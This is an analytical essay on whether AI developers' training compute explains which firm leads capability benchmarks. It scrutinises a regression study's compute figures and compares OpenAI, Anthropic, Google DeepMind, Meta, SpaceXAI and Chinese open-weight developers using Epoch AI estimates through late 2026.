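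Differences between individual models matter more than most of the gaps in the table. A 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to about 1.3 in log-odds, so if a developer's 90th-percentile model scored 70%, its 10th-percentile model would score about 40% with the same compute. The real spread is probably narrower, because ε also includes any error in a model's compute figure.

### The missing evidence on the leading firms

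At face value, the study supports the compute reading's assumption that the leading firms' methods are close to equal. Its estimates imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer, Anthropic 9 times and xAI 13 times.

But these estimates are extremely imprecise. If we treat the slope as exact, a rough 95% interval for OpenAI runs from one-fifth of a small developer's efficiency to about 550 times that efficiency. All three firms apparently had fewer than the four models the study usually required, and Mertens and colleagues included them because they were too important to leave out. The ranking is also unstable. For the larger models alone, the same calculation makes OpenAI 1.8 times and xAI 2.9 times as efficient as Anthropic. That would contradict Daniela Amodei's claim that Anthropic does more with less, but there are too few models to be sure.

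### Two doubtful figures for compute

Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published a figure, so they used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they warn that such estimates are very uncertain.

This figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is hard to believe. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024, two months before it released the model. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have taken all of those chips about ten months, leaving none to serve ChatGPT or test ideas. The $500 million that Denain and Wu give for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would also have been too little, since at $2 an hour it would buy only about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

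If the true figure were ten times lower, compute's contribution to the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1 in log-odds, with the slope held fixed. GPT-4.5's penalty for inefficiency would shrink from 1.3 to about 0.5. Compute would still account for more than 80% of the rise, so this error alone wouldn't overturn the main result.

To check that the result doesn't depend on LifeArchitect.ai, Mertens and colleagues removed the 16 models whose figures came from there. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2%, and they credited compute with 1.5 of the rise from Llama 2. (Their table gives the total rise as 2.5, which must be a mistake, because the two scores differ by only about 1.8 in log-odds.)

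A worse problem with this check is that it puts DeepSeek-V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 17 times the 3.7 × 10²⁴ that follows from DeepSeek's own report. This is probably because Mertens and colleagues multiply the number of training tokens by all of a model's weights, although DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its weights for each token. With the lower figure, compute would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8, less than a third. The mistake would also help to explain why DeepSeek looks like the least efficient of the named developers. Correcting every model of this kind might also change the slope, so these numbers are rough. But the check can't show that compute dominated the frontier, because it overstates the compute of the frontier model it relies on.

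The results held up better in the other checks. They were similar when Mertens and colleagues changed the shape of the curve, replaced their three long periods with quarters or a smooth trend, or added IBM, Mistral and Tencent to the named developers. The effect of compute didn't change significantly over the period. On a test of difficult mathematics, compute still explained about three quarters of performance at the frontier, though shared progress had the same effect as 11 times the compute and the spread within firms grew to 186-fold. When they added ten reasoning models, including o1, frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. The leading firms now all sell reasoning models, so the study's findings may apply less well to 2026.

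### Why the frontier rose and who led it

Even with perfect data, the 80–90% figure would mostly explain how the frontier rose over two years, not which firm led at any one time. Similarly, age explains most of how much a class of schoolchildren grows over five years, but very little about which child is tallest.

Firms at the frontier differ fairly little in compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. Those advantages correspond to 0.13 and 0.36 in log-odds under the larger slope, while the difference between a firm's more and less efficient models corresponds to 1.3. Even if most of that spread came from bad data, a firm could easily gain or lose more through the quality of one model than through its share of the world's chips.

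The gaps are also small when measured in time. Training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, and better methods and data multiply its effect tenfold a year, so effective compute grows about 50-fold a year. At that rate, if firms devote equal shares of their chips to training, a 1.5-fold gap in compute equals about five weeks of progress and a 2.8-fold gap about three months. The leading firms released new models every month or two in 2026, so a firm could be ahead simply because it had released its model more recently.

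### Chips owned, rented and used for research

Google owns the most computing power, equal to about 5 million H100s, followed by Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The highest-scoring models, however, belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips.

The compute a developer can use is a better measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how its researchers estimate this from electrical capacity, reported spending and satellite images of data centres. The table shows their estimates beside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Compute is in millions of H100 equivalents, with 90% ranges for 2025. A dash means Epoch AI's comparison of leading models at that date included none from the firm.

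| Developer | Compute, Dec 2024 | Compute, Dec 2025 | Index score, Nov 2025 | Index score, Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 151 | 169 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 153 | 166 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 152 | 169 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | — | — |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | — | — |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither firm says how it divides its chips among different uses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used just under half of the Google chips in operation at the end of 2025. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

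Firms also differ in how much of their compute goes to serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, or roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. If Anthropic divided its chips the way it divided its spending, about 60% went to research and training, or roughly 700,000. Counting only research and training, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic shrinks from 1.5 times to about 1.2 times. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that DeepMind may have used around a million for research. The three firms may therefore have had similar amounts of compute for developing models.

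OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, about twice Anthropic's $4.1 billion, but spending is an imperfect measure of how much compute a firm has. Epoch AI suggests several reasons the two might not match, including the cheaper Amazon and Google chips that Anthropic rents and the possibility that much of Anthropic's growth came late in the year. The firm that spends the most on compute may therefore not have the most, which complicates the claim that the largest buyer will lead.

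An AI firm may use a data centre that another company owns. Anthropic, for example, is the main or only user of Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, where Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its own Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. When Epoch AI compared them, Rainier was more powerful than OpenAI's best-known site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, but OpenAI had more compute in total, spread over more sites.

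### Who has led the index

Anthropic led the index in June 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it spent less on rented compute that year than OpenAI did (about $2.5 billion, compared with $6.8 billion).

By November 2025 the top three firms were almost level. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists scores of 153 for Google's best model, 152 for Anthropic's and 151 for a recent OpenAI model. Google DeepMind may well have had the most compute then, but a one-point lead is weak evidence that its compute put it ahead.

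Anthropic took the lead in June 2026 for the first time in two years, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to ProPakistani. Anthropic had announced the first of its Mythos models in April, a month before it agreed to rent Colossus 1 from SpaceX, so it can't have used those chips to build that model.

OpenAI led again with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 still led on software, 167 to 164. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Astra 169, tied with Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5.1 166, though neither Astra nor Fable 5.1 had changed in the meantime. Epoch AI's scores can shift by two or three points as it adds results, so a one-point lead means very little.

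Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the index. The best score rose by about 20 points in a year, so each point represented two to three weeks of progress.

Other tests rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from the fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, law, biology and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first but did badly at software engineering. Someone who wants a model to write software could therefore reasonably call Anthropic the leader, while someone in finance might choose OpenAI. The two firms are probably good at different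 things because of their choices about training data and objectives, since a larger stock of chips doesn't explain the difference.

Google's results are the hardest to explain if compute determines which firm leads. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of both 2024 and 2025. Yet Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon, at 166, was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. So for about eight months, Google had a weaker model than its competitors despite having at least as many chips. Google might have held back a better model or given more of its compute to other work, but the simplest explanation is that it had fallen behind in methods or execution.

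### What became of xAI's advantage

SpaceX's Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated that it could supply 946 megawatts to its computing equipment. In February 2025, Romero thought xAI's chips might leave it better placed than OpenAI and Anthropic, but that hadn't happened by late 2026.

In July xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks at a lower price, but that SpaceXAI didn't claim it beat rivals' largest and latest models. That month Musk wrote that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", which was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026). In September 2025 he had said that winning was never a possible outcome for Anthropic.

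24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that the two models shared first place in August, with a score of 59, on an index of how well models use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. But in November Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). His admission about Grok 4.8 is more believable than his forecast for Grok 5 because it went against his commercial interest.

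xAI probably never had the most compute, so this isn't clearly a failure of the compute reading. By Epoch AI's figures, xAI had about half as much compute as OpenAI and slightly less than Anthropic at the end of 2024, shortly before it released Grok 3. Romero was impressed by Colossus 1, an enormous cluster at a single site. OpenAI had more chips in total, but it had hundreds of millions of users to serve. xAI could put most of its chips into one model, which may be how it caught up.

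xAI then fell further behind in compute. Its supply tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's nearly sixfold. (Anthropic's growth is uncertain, because Epoch AI estimated its compute from spending in 2024 and from electrical capacity in 2025.) Musk had predicted that the company that scaled hardware fastest would lead. By these estimates that company was Anthropic, so his rule did better than his forecast about who would win by it.

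SpaceX, which owned the largest data centre, built much more in 2026, and by the middle of the year its fleet was equal to 1.4 million H100s. Its competitor Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1 and perhaps some of Colossus 2, so Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s for itself. Google, another competitor, was due to rent a further 110,000 chips from October, equal to about 280,000 H100s, for $920 million a month, and the start-up Reflection AI had a smaller contract. Unless SpaceX added chips as fast as it rented them out, its own laboratory would have the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s left.

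SpaceXAI still had a lot of compute. Its 1.1 million in mid-2026 was close to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, six months before Fable 5 took the lead on the index. If Grok 5 overtakes Anthropic's models in early 2027, the delay will look mostly like the time it takes to develop a model after getting the chips. If it doesn't, a shortage of chips will be a less plausible explanation for why SpaceXAI trails.

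### Meta and Anthropic with similar compute

Meta is a better example of a firm whose compute hasn't put it in the lead. At the end of 2024, its AI laboratory probably had slightly more compute than Anthropic, though the uncertainty is large enough that either could have had more. Meta also had a cluster of 100,000 H100s that it planned to use for frontier models.

The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, a model Meta never released. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then promised the new Superintelligence Labs "by far the greatest compute per researcher", and by the end of 2025 the lab had about 80% as much compute as Anthropic. A year and a half after Behemoth, Anthropic was tied for first on the index, and Mantell and Stewart's list of the leading models included none from Meta.

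This case is the closest available to a direct test, which would give two firms the same compute and compare their models. It suggests that people and methods made a large difference, but it covers only one pair of firms, and Anthropic's compute grew faster in 2025.

### Firms with a tenth of the compute

The view that firms with more compute lead holds up better when the comparison includes firms with far less compute. The best of these are Chinese developers that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. On a cybersecurity version of the index, Mantell and Stewart give Z.ai's GLM-5.3 a score of 160, while the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, score 171. GLM-5.3 was about level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier.

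Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. If effective compute at the frontier grows 50-fold a year, a firm with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should be about seven months behind. That is close to the observed gap, but the calculation is too rough for the close match to mean much. Given Epoch AI's uncertainty about how fast methods improve, the expected lag could be anywhere from 5 to 12 months. Distillation could shorten it, and export controls could lengthen it.

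On general tasks the gap was smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores to estimate that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A frontier firm might be about that far behind between releases. But customers who care about the hardest work may still notice the difference, since public benchmarks are the easiest target for a developer trying to catch up.

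Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at about six months behind. Amazon owned far more compute than any Chinese developer could plausibly use, yet its model was further behind than Kimi. Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap, so it may not have tried to build the best model it could. It also earns money by renting chips to Anthropic, in which it owns shares. A firm can do well from AI without using its chips to train its own models, so Amazon's position is weak evidence of how good a model it could train with all its chips.

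### What five firms can settle

So far, a firm has needed compute on roughly the leaders' scale to lead, but it hasn't needed the most. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led the index at different times, and no developer with a tenth of their compute has led it. Anthropic led in June 2024 and June 2026 with less compute than OpenAI. Having plenty of compute hasn't been enough for Meta or SpaceXAI to lead, and Google fell behind for most of a year despite having about as much as any other firm.

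There are too few firms for much confidence in any of this. In the table, the three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 also had the best models in October 2026. If compute made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in ten. Looking at more dates helps less than it might seem to, because the same firms reappear with many of the same people, and a good model brings in money for more chips. The comparison also leaves out any better models that the firms kept for their own use.

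The compute estimates are uncertain enough to change how the results should be interpreted. If DeepMind's true figure was near the top of its range, it had comfortably more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Google's narrow lead that November would then fit the view that the firm with the most compute leads, but its weak results for most of 2026 would be even harder to reconcile with that view.
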